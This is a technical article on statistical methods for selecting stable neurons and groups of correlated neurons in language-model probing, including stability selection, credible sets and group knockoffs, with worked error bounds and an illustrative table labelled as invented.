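Blicharz and Grunwald kept neurons that appeared in at least 12 of 15 cross-validation lists, which resembles stability selection with a threshold of 0.8. The formula does not apply to their procedure, because the step that squares q/p requires two selections from separate data. Each of their training sets holds 80% of the texts, so any two overlap. Putting their list lengths into the formula would give values between 0.6 and 1.3, but these are not valid bounds. Hofner and colleagues stress that the half-size subsample is essential to the proof, and that larger subsamples would need a new bound.

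Larger training sets also produce higher frequencies for neurons just above the cut-off. Suppose a selector scores each neuron by an average over the examples and keeps those above a fixed value. If one example contributes variance σ², the score on m of the n examples varies around the full-data score with variance

σ²(1/m − 1/n)

The variance of a neuron's score across half-samples is σ²/n, the same as the sampling variance of the full-data score. Across 80% training sets the variance is a quarter of that, so the standard deviation is half as large. To reach a frequency of 0.8 on half-samples, a neuron needs a full-data score 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off. On 80% training sets it needs only 0.42 standard errors, which would give a frequency of 0.66 on half-samples. An L1 probe will follow this calculation only roughly, but some neurons that reach 0.8 on 80% training sets would probably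 fall below it on half-samples.

### Complementary pairs

The original bound also applies only to selection frequencies computed over every possible half-sample, and there are far too many to run. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, fixed this by running the selector on both halves of each split. With these complementary pairs, the bound holds for any number of pairs, even one. They recommend 50 pairs, which means 100 fits.

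They also dropped the assumptions about exchangeability and random guessing by changing what the bound counts. Instead of noise variables, it counts variables that the selector would rarely choose. Let p_k be the probability that the selector picks neuron k on a fresh half-size sample. The neuron then passes the threshold with a probability of at most

p_k² / (2π − 1)

With a threshold of π = 0.8, the upper bound on the probability that stability selection keeps a neuron is 1.7% for a neuron that the selector would pick in 10% of fresh samples, 15% for one it would pick in 30%, and 42% for one it would pick in 50%.

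This guarantee suits neuron lists well because it describes what would happen with new data and doesn't require defining the true set of neurons. It is much weaker for neurons in the middle of the range than for those the selector almost never picks. By default, Shah and Samworth count only neurons whose p_k is below the average, q/p, and the bound is then 1.0 as before. In BERT, however, that average is 0.8%, so the count excludes a neuron that the selector would pick in one sample out of ten. If a researcher instead counts every neuron with p_k up to 0.2, the bound is a third of the number of such neurons on an average half-sample list. With 25 such neurons on that list, up to eight could be expected to pass.

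Hofner and colleagues argue that a noise variable is hard to regard as noise if it is so strongly correlated with the signal that the selector picks it more often than average. This is reasonable for prediction, but a localization claim is about which neuron the network relies on, and the argument would count a near-copy of that neuron as a correct selection.

Under the mild extra assumption that the share of double selections has a single-peaked distribution for each rarely selected neuron, the bound for BERT falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The researcher can instead keep the bound at 1.0 and lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.66. In simulations by Hofner and colleagues, the average number of false selections exceeded this tighter bound in 1.2% of settings.

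### Randomised penalties

Subsampling cannot correct a selector that makes the same mistake on every subsample. In Zhao and Yu's example of lasso failure, the lasso always selects an irrelevant variable that is largely a mixture of two relevant ones, so that variable's inclusion frequency would be close to 1.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's remedy is the randomised lasso, which draws a separate random penalty for each variable in every fit. The penalties lie between λ and λ/α, where α is a number between 0 and 1 such as 0.5. Multiplying each variable by a random factor between α and 1 and then running an ordinary lasso has the same effect. In some fits, an irrelevant variable that is correlated with the relevant ones gets a much higher penalty than they do and drops out. In a simulation with 200 variables, the ordinary lasso always included one irrelevant variable that was correlated with both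 relevant ones. The randomised lasso selected that variable much less often and still selected the two relevant ones almost every time.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010) prove that stability selection with the randomised lasso can find the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails. The proof requires that no small group of variables be close to linearly dependent, which excludes near-copies. Near-copies tend to be selected in different resamples, which splits the inclusions between them.

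In one test they used expression levels of 4,088 genes from 115 samples and shuffled all but six genes, so that only those six could be related to the outcome. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. Ordinary stability selection clearly separated four of the six from the shuffled genes, and the randomised version separated all six.

Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, reported less favourable results when they compared rankings by inclusion frequency with rankings by the weights of a single lasso fit. Most of their simulations had 1,000 variables, 20 of them informative, and they counted how many of the top 20 ranked variables were informative. Ordinary stability selection did not consistently beat the lasso. Its more certain benefit is that it shows how often each variable is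 selected across subsamples, which a single fit cannot do.

### Versions for 10,000 to 350,000 neurons

The network has to process the texts only once, so the extra compute goes to the probe fits. When there are more neurons than examples, Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that 100 half-size fits take as much compute as 25 full ones, or about three times as much as ten-fold cross-validation. If compute grows in proportion to the number of examples, the ratio is about 5.5. The six text generators in the BERT experiment would need 600 half-size fits in place of the 90 larger ones. That is a reasonable amount of compute for a list of neurons that other people will rely on.

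Memory can be a limit for larger networks. With 2,000 examples and the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, the activations take up about 2.8 GB at four bytes each. Beinrucker and colleagues divide the variables at random into subsets and run the selector on each subset separately. With eight subsets and half-samples, each fit needs 0.17 GB, but 50 complementary pairs then require 800 fits. The division also means the probe can select both a neuron and its near-copy when they land in different subsets, which happens 87.5% of the time with eight subsets.

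Beinrucker and colleagues also split the examples into L parts instead of two, which gives a tighter bound. With four parts, lists of 75 neurons and a threshold of 0.75, the bound for BERT is 0.09, compared with 1.2 for two parts. But each fit uses less data, so the selector separates relevant neurons from irrelevant ones less reliably. They found only small practical differences between choices of L.

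*Integrated Path Stability Selection* (Melikechi and Miller, 2024) is another extension, intended to make stability selection less cautious. In its simulations with 1,000 variables, 20 of them relevant, older versions of stability selection usually made no false selections but found few of the relevant variables. The cross-validated lasso found about 14 of the 20, along with more than 50 irrelevant ones. The older versions' bounds on false selections are loose, and using those bounds to set the penalty makes it so strong that many relevant variables never enter the model.

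Melikechi and Miller transform each selection frequency x into (2x − 1)³, or zero if x is below one half, and average the results over the penalty range instead of taking the highest frequency. This needs no extra fits and gives a far lower bound on the expected number of false selections. In data on 1,908 genes from 62 tissue samples, the older versions of stability selection selected one, two and seven genes, and the two versions that use the average selected 11 and 16.

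However, their bound needs a stronger condition, that the probability of a selector picking a noise variable in both halves of three separate splits is at most (q/p)⁶. Separate splits reuse the same data, so a noise neuron that happens to correlate with the label in this dataset will tend to be selected in all of them. A noise neuron selected at exactly the average rate q/p could meet the condition only if the fraction of splits in which both halves select it were the same in every dataset. Noise variables often meet it anyway, because relevant variables make up most of the selected set and noise variables are selected much less often than average, but near-copies of relevant neurons probably don't.

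The table gives the bounds for 9,216 neurons and lists of 75. The values for the integrated version assume that, at every penalty, the list has 75 neurons and the neuron in question has a selection frequency of 0.8.

| Version | Probe fits | Threshold | Bound on false selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 on half the data | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Complementary pairs | 100 on half the data | 0.8 | 1.0, counting only rarely selected neurons |
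| Complementary pairs, single peak | 100 on half the data | 0.8 | 0.5, counting only rarely selected neurons |
| Four-way splits | 200 on a quarter of the data | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Integrated | 100 on half the data | 0.8 | 0.001 |

Complementary pairs seem the best default for neurons because their guarantee depends least on how activations are correlated. The other versions give much smaller bounds, but these are reliable only to the extent that their assumptions about noise neurons hold.

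*Nonparametric IPSS* (Melikechi, Dunson and Miller, 2024) extends the integrated version to any score that ranks variables, so an L1 probe isn't required. The paper's implementation, which scores variables with ensembles of decision trees, needs 200 evaluations by default and runs in under 20 seconds on a laptop for 500 samples and 5,000 variables. Mean difference takes even less compute, because one matrix multiplication gives the class averages of every neuron on every half-sample. This makes it practical even for 350,000 neurons.

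Some researchers first narrow down the candidate neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they kept 1,024 per layer. They should do this separately within each half-sample, because if they do it once on the full data, both halves influence which neurons remain and the two selections are no longer independent.

### Bootstrap samples and the Bolasso

Cavus and colleagues used the bootstrap instead of half-samples. A bootstrap sample is as large as the dataset but contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, because some are drawn more than once. Shah and Samworth found that the bootstrap gives very similar estimates of how often a variable is selected, but that most of their theory does not apply to it. Two bootstrap samples share examples, so selections from them are not independent.

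Repeated examples in a bootstrap sample can increase the number of noise neurons on a list. A score from a bootstrap sample contains both the error of the original sample and the error from redrawing it, so its variance is twice as large. Suppose a noise neuron enters the list when its covariance with the label is at least three standard errors from zero. Ignoring the other neurons, this happens 0.27% of the time with the original data and 3.4% of the time with a bootstrap sample, or for about 25 and 310 of 9,216 neurons. Half-samples have the same problem if the researcher doubles C to keep the relative penalty constant. In both cases, the neurons that appear in only a few resamples are likely to include many noise neurons, which the threshold has to remove.

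The bootstrap has a further problem when a researcher chooses C by cross-validation inside each resample. With five folds, about 55% of the held-out examples also appear in the training folds because of repeats. A probe that has memorized them looks more accurate than it is, which favours a weaker penalty and a longer list of selected neurons. The researcher can avoid this by keeping all copies of an example in the same fold, or by sampling without replacement.

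*Bolasso* (Bach, 2008) is an earlier and stricter way to use bootstrap samples. It runs the lasso on each sample (128 in Bach's simulations) and keeps only the variables selected every time. If the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, then with enough data the lasso almost always selects every relevant variable, but selects each irrelevant one in only some samples. Intersecting many lists should therefore leave only the relevant variables, even when the irrepresentable condition fails.

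In a simulation with 16 variables where the condition failed, the Bolasso reliably recovered the correct set over a range of penalties, while the ordinary lasso did not at any penalty. The theory assumes a fixed number of variables while the sample grows, which does not describe a probe with more neurons than examples. *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (Bach, 2009) later extended the method to many variables with a two-step procedure.

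If a neuron must be selected in all 128 bootstrap samples, one that the lasso selects with 99% probability in each sample has only a 28% chance of being kept. Bach also tested a softer version that keeps variables selected in at least 90% of the samples. On one of four real datasets, the strict version's prediction error was 2.7 times that of the ordinary lasso, while the softer version's was about the same as the lasso's. The softer version is the more sensible choice for neuron lists.

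### How many resamples a frequency needs

An inclusion frequency π estimated from B independent resamples has a standard error of

√(π(1 − π)/B)

For a neuron with an inclusion frequency of 0.8, the standard error of the estimated frequency is 0.04 with 100 resamples and 0.18 with five. A neuron that the selector picks in 60% of all possible resamples has a 34% chance of appearing in at least four out of five, a 9% chance of appearing in at least 12 out of 15, and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in at least 80 out of 100. Five refits, as Cavus and colleagues used, can show that a list is unstable as a whole, but they can't reliably identify which neurons are stable. Fifteen overlapping training sets are better, but the result still depends a good deal on chance.

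Drawing more resamples makes the inclusion frequency more precise for the dataset at hand, but does not remove the chance variation from collecting that dataset. A neuron whose true score lies exactly at the cut-off would be included in half of new samples, whatever their size. In any one dataset, however, its score may be too high or too low by chance, and the half-samples vary around that wrong value. For a selector based on averages, the neuron's inclusion frequency is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however many half-samples the researcher draws, so it will be 0.8 or higher in one dataset out of five.

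An inclusion frequency of 0.8 does not mean that another research team would have an 80% chance of selecting the neuron in its own data. A frequency near 1 is much stronger evidence than one just above the threshold. If there is enough data, a second, independent sample is a more direct test than any number of additional resamples.

### Whether a neuron keeps its concept label

Resampling can also be used when researchers start with a neuron and look for the concept that best describes it, as many do, rather than starting with a concept and looking for neurons. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw 100 bootstrap samples of the probing data, run a labelling method on each and count how often each concept ranks first. They then build a set of concepts for the neuron, adding the most frequent first, until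 it covers at least 95 of the 100 runs.

Two labelling methods were tested on three image classifiers. NetDissect compares a neuron's activations with images that people have annotated, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model that links images and text. The table shows how often the most frequent label came up and how many concepts were needed to cover 90% of the runs, both averaged over neurons.

| Model | NetDissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: top label | NetDissect: concepts needed | CLIP-Dissect: concepts needed |
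|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

The stability of a label thus depends on the combination of method and model. NetDissect was more stable on two of the classifiers, but on ConvNeXt-Base its most frequent label appeared in just over a quarter of the runs. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because two labels with nearly the same meaning count as different concepts. In one test, 100 runs added only about 30% to the running time of CLIP-Dissect, since the runs can share the recorded activations.

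Yan and colleagues also state a guarantee that the set contains the correct concept with high probability. It requires that the correct concept be among the candidates and that its true similarity to the neuron exceed that of every other candidate by a margin Δ. The guarantee is built from the probability that a single run picks the wrong concept. If accuracy is the measure of similarity, their results imply that this probability is at most

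2|C| · exp(−nΔ²/2)

where n is the number of images and |C| the number of candidate concepts. With 10,000 images and 1,198 concepts, this is 0.9% for a margin of 0.05 and 80% for a margin of 0.04. Researchers do not know the margin in advance, so they cannot tell which case they are in.

The proof also treats the bootstrap runs as independent trials, although all of them draw on the same images. If those images happen to favour a wrong concept, most of the runs will return it, and additional runs will not correct the error. Inclusion frequencies have the same limitation. Oddly, the formula for the guarantee also drops to zero when all the runs agree on one concept. The concept sets are useful for showing how much a label varies, but researchers should not present them as confidence sets with known coverage.

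### What to report

A reader can judge how stable a neuron list is if the researcher reports four things:

- The inclusion frequency of every neuron that the selector picked at least once, including those below the threshold. Readers can then apply their own threshold. This matters for activations because Hofner and colleagues found that results depend more on the threshold when variables are correlated. The frequencies are also all that anyone needs to calculate the stability index by Nogueira and colleagues.
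- The resampling scheme: how many samples, of what size, and with or without replacement. The researcher should say whether the unit of sampling is a word, a text or a question, and whether each sample keeps the class proportions, as Shah and Samworth recommend for labels. If the choice of C or any narrowing of the candidates took place outside the resampling, the report should mention that too.
- The range of penalties, along with the number of examples in each fit, since C means little without it, and the average number of neurons selected. With ranking by mean difference, the list lengths take the place of the penalties.
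- The number of neurons ever selected, which shows how much turnover lies behind the stable ones. The number of resamples belongs next to it, because the total can only grow as runs are added.

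## Reporting groups of correlated neurons

Inclusion frequencies understate the importance of neurons that have close substitutes. Suppose a researcher fits an L1 probe on 100 half-samples, and neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.97. The probe selects A in 52 half-samples and B in 47, never both, and it selects an unrelated neuron C in 70. With a threshold of 0.6, the researcher keeps C and drops A and B. Yet the probe selects one of the pair in 52 + 47 = 99 half-samples, so the signal that A and B share is more repeatable than C.

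The researcher can avoid this by reporting A and B as one group with a frequency of 0.99. The two separate frequencies are not enough to calculate that figure. If the probe had selected B only in half-samples where it also selected A, the group frequency would be 0.52. Reporting groups therefore requires the full list of selected neurons from every half-sample.

### How near-copies split the vote

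Shah and Samworth described correlated variables as splitting the vote, and Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that this happens with the lasso. In their setting, the response depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less strongly, on an observed variable X₃. The researcher observes the hidden variable only through two copies, each with a little independent noise. As the sample grows and the noise shrinks, the probability that the lasso selects a given copy first and X₃ second approaches one half. Under stability selection, X₃ therefore has a selection frequency near 1 and each copy has an expected frequency near 0.5, although either copy predicts the response better than X₃. With ten equally good copies, each would have a frequency of about 0.1.

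These are averages over many datasets, and within one dataset the split is rarely even. If the selector compares simple averages, A's share of the selections is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as with a neuron exactly at the cut-off. With a threshold of 0.6, neither copy passes in about 20% of datasets. In the other 80% one copy passes, which looks like a firm finding, but another team could just as easily find the other one.

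Faletto and Bien also simulated 200 observations of 100 variables, of which ten were copies of a strong hidden signal, ten were weaker signals and 80 were noise. Many of the weaker signals were selected more often than the copies, and stability selection predicted worse than the plain lasso for most list lengths. It also had the best stability score for most list lengths, because it tended to leave out the copies, whose selection changed from run to run. A researcher who compares selectors by stability alone could therefore prefer one that misses the strongest signal.

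### Clustering before or after the selection

One remedy is to cluster the neurons by correlation, replace each group with a single value, and run the probe on those values. The value can be the average of the members' activations, with the sign flipped for negatively correlated members, or the activation of one member. Clustering alone gives no error guarantee, but any selector, including stability selection, can run on the group values. If the researcher picks the member that best predicts the label, they must make that choice within each half-sample.

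Faletto and Bien's cluster stability selection fits the probe on individual neurons and uses groups only for counting. The researcher divides the neurons into groups in advance, runs the probe on complementary half-samples, and reports the groups whose selection frequency passes a threshold. A group's frequency is the share of half-samples in which the probe selects at least one of its members. Shah and Samworth's bound applies to groups as it does to neurons, however the neurons are divided. With 5,000 groups in BERT and a threshold of 0.8, if the probe selects neurons from 70 groups on average, the expected number of rarely selected groups that pass is at most 70²/(0.6 × 5,000), or about 1.6.

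The bound does not cover groups that the probe often selects by chance, which can happen when a group is large. If the probe selects each irrelevant neuron in 0.8% of half-samples, independently of the others, it selects at least one member of a group of 100 in 55% of half-samples, and of a group of 200 in 80%. Near-copies inflate the group's selection frequency much less because their scores rise and fall together, so the risk is in large, loosely correlated groups. Rerunning the procedure with shuffled labels would show how often the probe selects each group when there is no signal.

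The method can also turn each group into one predictor by averaging its members. In the simulations, averaging gave better predictions and more stable selections than keeping only the member with the highest frequency. Keeping one member also brings back the original localization problem, because the report would include A and omit B.

### The elastic net as a probing habit

Dalvi and colleagues introduced the elastic net to neuron probing in 2019, and later studies, including the comparison by Fan and colleagues, continued to use it. Using it in stability selection would raise the selection frequencies of both A and B, but it would also select more neurons, which would weaken the error bound. If the lists doubled from 75 to 150 neurons, the bound on false selections for BERT would rise from 1.0 to 4.1.

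The elastic net also returns a flat list, which does not show which neurons are alternatives to each other. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four variables. Variable 1 is identical to 2, variable 3 is identical to 4, and only 1 and 4 affect the response. The elastic net selects all four, which implies that all four matter, but the data support only the conclusion that 1 or 2 matters and that 3 or 4 matters.

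They also point out that the elastic net gives identical variables equal weights only once the fit has converged, and that standard software can give them substantially different weights.

### Credible sets

Wang and colleagues designed their method, the sum of single effects or SuSiE, to produce "1 or 2" conclusions directly. It writes the weights of a linear regression as a sum of L components, each with exactly one non-zero weight. On activations, the fit would run as follows:

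1. Predict the label from each neuron alone, and convert the quality of these fits into a probability for each neuron that it is the one with the non-zero weight.
2. Subtract the average prediction under these probabilities from the label.
3. Fit the next component to what remains, and cycle through all L components until the results settle.
4. For each component, add neurons in order of probability until the total reaches 95%.

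The neurons from step 4 form a 95% credible set. If the model is right, the set has at least a 95% probability of containing a neuron with a non-zero weight. For A and B, the set would be {A, B}, with a probability of about 0.5 for each. *Prescreen, Then Subsample* (2026), a paper on biomedical data, describes the same vote splitting in these individual probabilities, which can be low for every member of a correlated set. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, a set of 37 variables contained a real effect although each variable had a small probability.

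When L is larger than the number of real effects, the extra components spread over many unrelated variables. Wang and colleagues therefore discard any set containing a pair of variables with an absolute correlation below 0.5. *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (2022) calls this filter heuristic and argues that a different way of extracting sets from the same fit can find many more effects.

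Wang and colleagues tested the method on real human genetic data with simulated responses. With one real effect, 98% of the sets contained it, and their median size was three. With five real effects, 90% of the sets contained a real effect, but together they covered only 37% of the real effects. Those effects were weak and the data came from only 574 people, so the method may do better on a probing dataset with thousands of examples. But a probe may also need dozens of neurons rather than five.

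The computation is manageable, since fitting SuSiE to 1,000 examples and 50,000 variables with L = 10 took 43 seconds. The time per cycle is proportional to the number of examples times the number of variables, so 2,000 responses and the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B would take about ten minutes if the number of cycles stayed the same. SuSiE assumes a continuous outcome with normal noise, but probing labels are binary. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) adapts it to survival times by changing the one-variable fits, and logistic fits could be used for binary labels. SuSiE's fitting algorithm can also get stuck at a poor solution, as it did when Wang and colleagues used it to detect sudden changes in a sequence.

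Credible sets become smaller with more data, even when the neurons they drop are almost as good. If only A has a real weight, the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of A over B is

z²(1 − ρ²)/2

where ρ is their correlation and z is A's estimated weight divided by its standard error. A gets 95% of the probability when this reaches about 2.9, which requires z ≈ 10 at ρ = 0.97 and z ≈ 17 at ρ = 0.99. With 7,500 texts, a neuron whose correlation with the label is only 0.2 already has z ≈ 18. Its credible set would then usually exclude a copy with a correlation of 0.99. This is correct for the regression, but the copy predicts the label almost equally well and the network may use both. A researcher should therefore list the close correlates of each set's members next to the set.

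### Group knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial variable that imitates a real one but has no connection to the label beyond what the real variables explain. *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (Dai and Barber, 2016) extends the idea from single variables to groups. The researcher generates knockoffs for every group without looking at the labels, then fits a probe to the real groups and knockoffs together, selecting or dropping each group as a whole. A real group counts as a win if it enters the model at a stronger penalty than its knockoff, and as a loss if its knockoff enters first. An irrelevant group is as likely to lose as to win, so the number of losses estimates the number of false wins.

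For a target error rate q, the procedure keeps winning groups down to the weakest entry penalty at which

(1 + losses) / wins ≤ q

The share of irrelevant groups among those reported is then at most q on average. Even with no losses the ratio is 1/wins, so at q = 0.1 the procedure returns either no groups or at least ten. It would therefore be of little use for hallucination probes that select between four and ten neurons.

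Single-neuron knockoffs work poorly when activations are correlated. A's knockoff must have the same correlation with B as A does, here 0.97, so A and its knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.88, which makes them hard for the probe to distinguish. Knockoffs for the group {A, B} need to preserve only the correlations with neurons outside the group, so they can differ much more from the originals. In simulations with 200 groups of five variables, Dai and Barber found that single-variable knockoffs missed more and more real effects as the correlation within groups rose to 0.9, while group knockoffs lost little power.

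Their version needs at least as many examples as variables, so it cannot be used for the BERT experiment, which has 9,216 neurons and 7,500 texts. *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* (Chu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a later version that instead assumes the variables' distribution is known. This suits neurons well, because a researcher can estimate their averages and correlations from as much unlabelled text of the same kind as needed. The method is exact if activations are normally distributed and approximate otherwise.

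Memory is the obstacle in larger networks. A correlation matrix for BERT's neurons and their knockoffs takes 2.7 GB in double precision, and one for Gemma 3 4B would take 3.9 TB. Chu and colleagues reduce the memory needed for genetic data by exploiting conditional independence between variables, but neurons may not have an equally convenient structure. Knockoffs are also random, so drawing them again can change which groups are selected from the same data. Chu and colleagues' software can generate several knockoffs per variable and combine them, partly to make the results more stable.

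### Choosing the groups

Cluster stability selection and group knockoffs both need groups that the researcher fixes without using the labels. Otherwise the result can be uninformative. For example, a group of every neuron that the probe ever selected has a selection frequency of 1 by construction.

Labels can also affect the groups indirectly, because a shared response to the label is enough to make two neurons correlate. Clustering on the probing data therefore tends to merge good predictors. Computing the correlations on a large body of unlabelled text avoids this and makes the estimates more precise. With 1,000 examples, an estimated correlation near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.015, so a pair with a true correlation of 0.72 falls below a cut-off of 0.7 in about one sample in ten. With 100,000 independent examples, it almost never does.

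The correlation cut-off determines how many neurons the report names. When Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's neurons, groups contained 1.2 neurons on average at a required average correlation of about 0.9, 2.0 neurons at 0.7, and 6.7 at 0.3. A report with 75 groups of average size would therefore name about 93, 150 or 500 neurons. The totals would probably be higher, because larger groups have more members that the probe could select.

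A group of 500 neurons localizes very little, but naming one neuron when any of several would do only appears more precise. Reporting each group's size and lowest internal correlation would let readers judge how much the result narrows the search. Reporting results at two cut-offs for that correlation, such as 0.9 and 0.7, would also help. Wang and colleagues had little need for this with their genetic data, because the lowest correlation in most sets was either above 0.95 or below 0.05, but activations may not have such a clear gap.

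The correlation matrix takes only about 0.34 GB in single precision for BERT, but would take 485 GB for Gemma 3 4B. Restricting the search to pairs in the same or adjacent layers would cut the Gemma matrix to about 28 GB. This restriction would miss few of the clusters that Dalvi and colleagues found among hidden-state coordinates, but feed-forward neurons may be correlated across more distant layers.

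### Uses on language models

Language-model researchers have hardly used these methods. Each of the closest examples from 2025 and 2026 either groups neurons or gives an error rate, but not both.

In *NeST*, Behrouzi and colleagues clustered safety neurons only after their probe had selected them. They used k-means to group selected neurons whose response strengths were similar across prompts. To make training more efficient, they gave all neurons in a group the same weight update. In Llama-3.2-1B, the training gradients were much more alike within groups than between them, which is evidence that the neurons in a group share a role in training.

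The grouping was a compromise between performance and the number of trained parameters. With this grouping, jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, got an unsafe answer 1.1% of the time after training. The rate was 1.5% with one group per layer and 0.3% with a separate update for every neuron, but the separate updates required about 13 times as many trained parameters.

This kind of clustering does not solve vote splitting. If the probe selects A and misses B, B never enters a group. K-means is also sensitive to activation strength, so two neurons that always fire together but at different strengths can end up in different clusters. Behrouzi and colleagues could use their clusters to test their explanation for why changing the seed altered the selection. If redundant neurons are responsible, a neuron selected under only one of two seeds should often share a cluster with a neuron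 selected under the other.

*NEAT* (2025) looks for neurons that encode a concept and switches them off in clusters. However, it forms the clusters by applying k-means to a single score per neuron, so neurons in the same cluster have similar importance but may not fire together.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to select features from a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, on the task of separating positive from negative movie reviews. The method needed more examples than features, so Enkhbayar cut the 32,768 features to the 512 most active, then selected 129 of those at a target error rate of 10%. Enkhbayar used knockoffs for single features and leaves testing groups first to future work.

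Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations. The method does not support this, because it limits false selections but does not guarantee finding every relevant feature, and it is most likely to miss those with close substitutes. Its control of the error rate also assumes the features are normally distributed, which is doubtful because autoencoder features are often exactly zero.

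The strongest evidence that groups are useful units comes from a study that did not use a probe. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and found the five most influential feed-forward neurons in each layer for every prompt. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their separate frequencies, then clustered them into groups. One group of six neurons promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing all six greatly changed the model's predictions, but removing any one of them had almost no effect.

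The six neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, so a search limited to adjacent layers would probably have broken up the group. Groups like these also far from fully explain the model. With at most 128 neurons per group, they explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts.

Regrouping existing results would take little extra work. Most of the hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected had a correlated partner, so comparing their bootstrap lists by group would show how much of the disagreement between lists comes from one partner replacing another.

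### Where groups can mislead

Group boundaries can be as unstable as neuron lists. Shilov and colleagues ran their clustering at six resolutions because no single one suited every mechanism, and the resulting groups overlap. Single linkage, which Faletto and Bien used on plant genetics, can also produce poor groups because it adds a neuron if its correlation with any one member passes a cut-off. If neurons A and B correlate at 0.7, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as −0.02. Requiring every pair in the group to pass the cut-off prevents this.

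Fixing the groups on a large sample and publishing them would let teams compare their results, even if other boundaries would have been equally reasonable. The alternative is a method such as SuSiE, which does not need group boundaries in advance. Wang and colleagues compared SuSiE with a method that tests groups from a fixed hierarchy. With five real effects, the median group size was 54 variables for the hierarchical method and seven for SuSiE, partly because a fixed hierarchy cannot report two variables in different branches as a pair.

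Two neurons can also be correlated in one dataset but not in another. A and B might both respond to French text, while only B responds to computer code. They would then be highly correlated in a dataset of French and English novels. A researcher can check for this by computing the correlations on both the probing data and a broader dataset. If two neurons are highly correlated only on the probing data, they are interchangeable for that probe but should not count as one unit of the network.

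Neurons that fire together may also have different effects on the model. A feed-forward neuron adds its output vector to the hidden state, scaled by its activation, and two correlated neurons can have unrelated or opposite vectors. A probe uses only the activations, so it treats the two as substitutes. Grouping by activation therefore supports claims about where the label can be read, but claims about what the neurons do require examining their outputs. *ADAG* (2026), which automatically labels clusters of neurons, describes each cluster by the input words that activate it and the output words it promotes or suppresses. Comparing output vectors within a group would be a simple first check. The authors could then remove the group's neurons one at a time and all together.

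### One result in three forms

The table extends the opening example to eight neurons, with invented numbers. The single list comes from one fit on all the data, and the frequencies come from 100 half-samples. Neurons E, F and G correlate with each other at 0.92 or more.

| Neuron | On the single list | Inclusion frequency | Group | Group frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.52 | A, B | 0.99 |
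| B | no | 0.47 | A, B | 0.99 |
| C | yes | 0.70 | C | 0.70 |
| D | yes | 0.96 | D | 0.96 |
| E | yes | 0.33 | E, F, G | 0.85 |
| F | no | 0.30 | E, F, G | 0.85 |
| G | no | 0.27 | E, F, G | 0.85 |
| H | yes | 0.12 | H | 0.12 |

- **Bare list:** A, C, D, E and H. A reader would have no reason to trust D more than H.
- **Inclusion frequencies, threshold 0.6:** C and D. H is correctly gone, but so are two signals that the probe used in most half-samples.
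- **Groups, threshold 0.6:** {A or B}, {C}, {D} and {E, F or G}. The report names seven neurons and four signals. At a threshold of 0.8, C drops out and the other three groups remain.

Suppose a second team runs the probe once on new data and gets B, C, D, G and a ninth neuron, I, which isn't strongly correlated with any other. The two teams' lists have two neurons in common out of eight in total, a Jaccard similarity of 0.25. If we count groups instead of neurons, they have four in common out of six, or 0.67.
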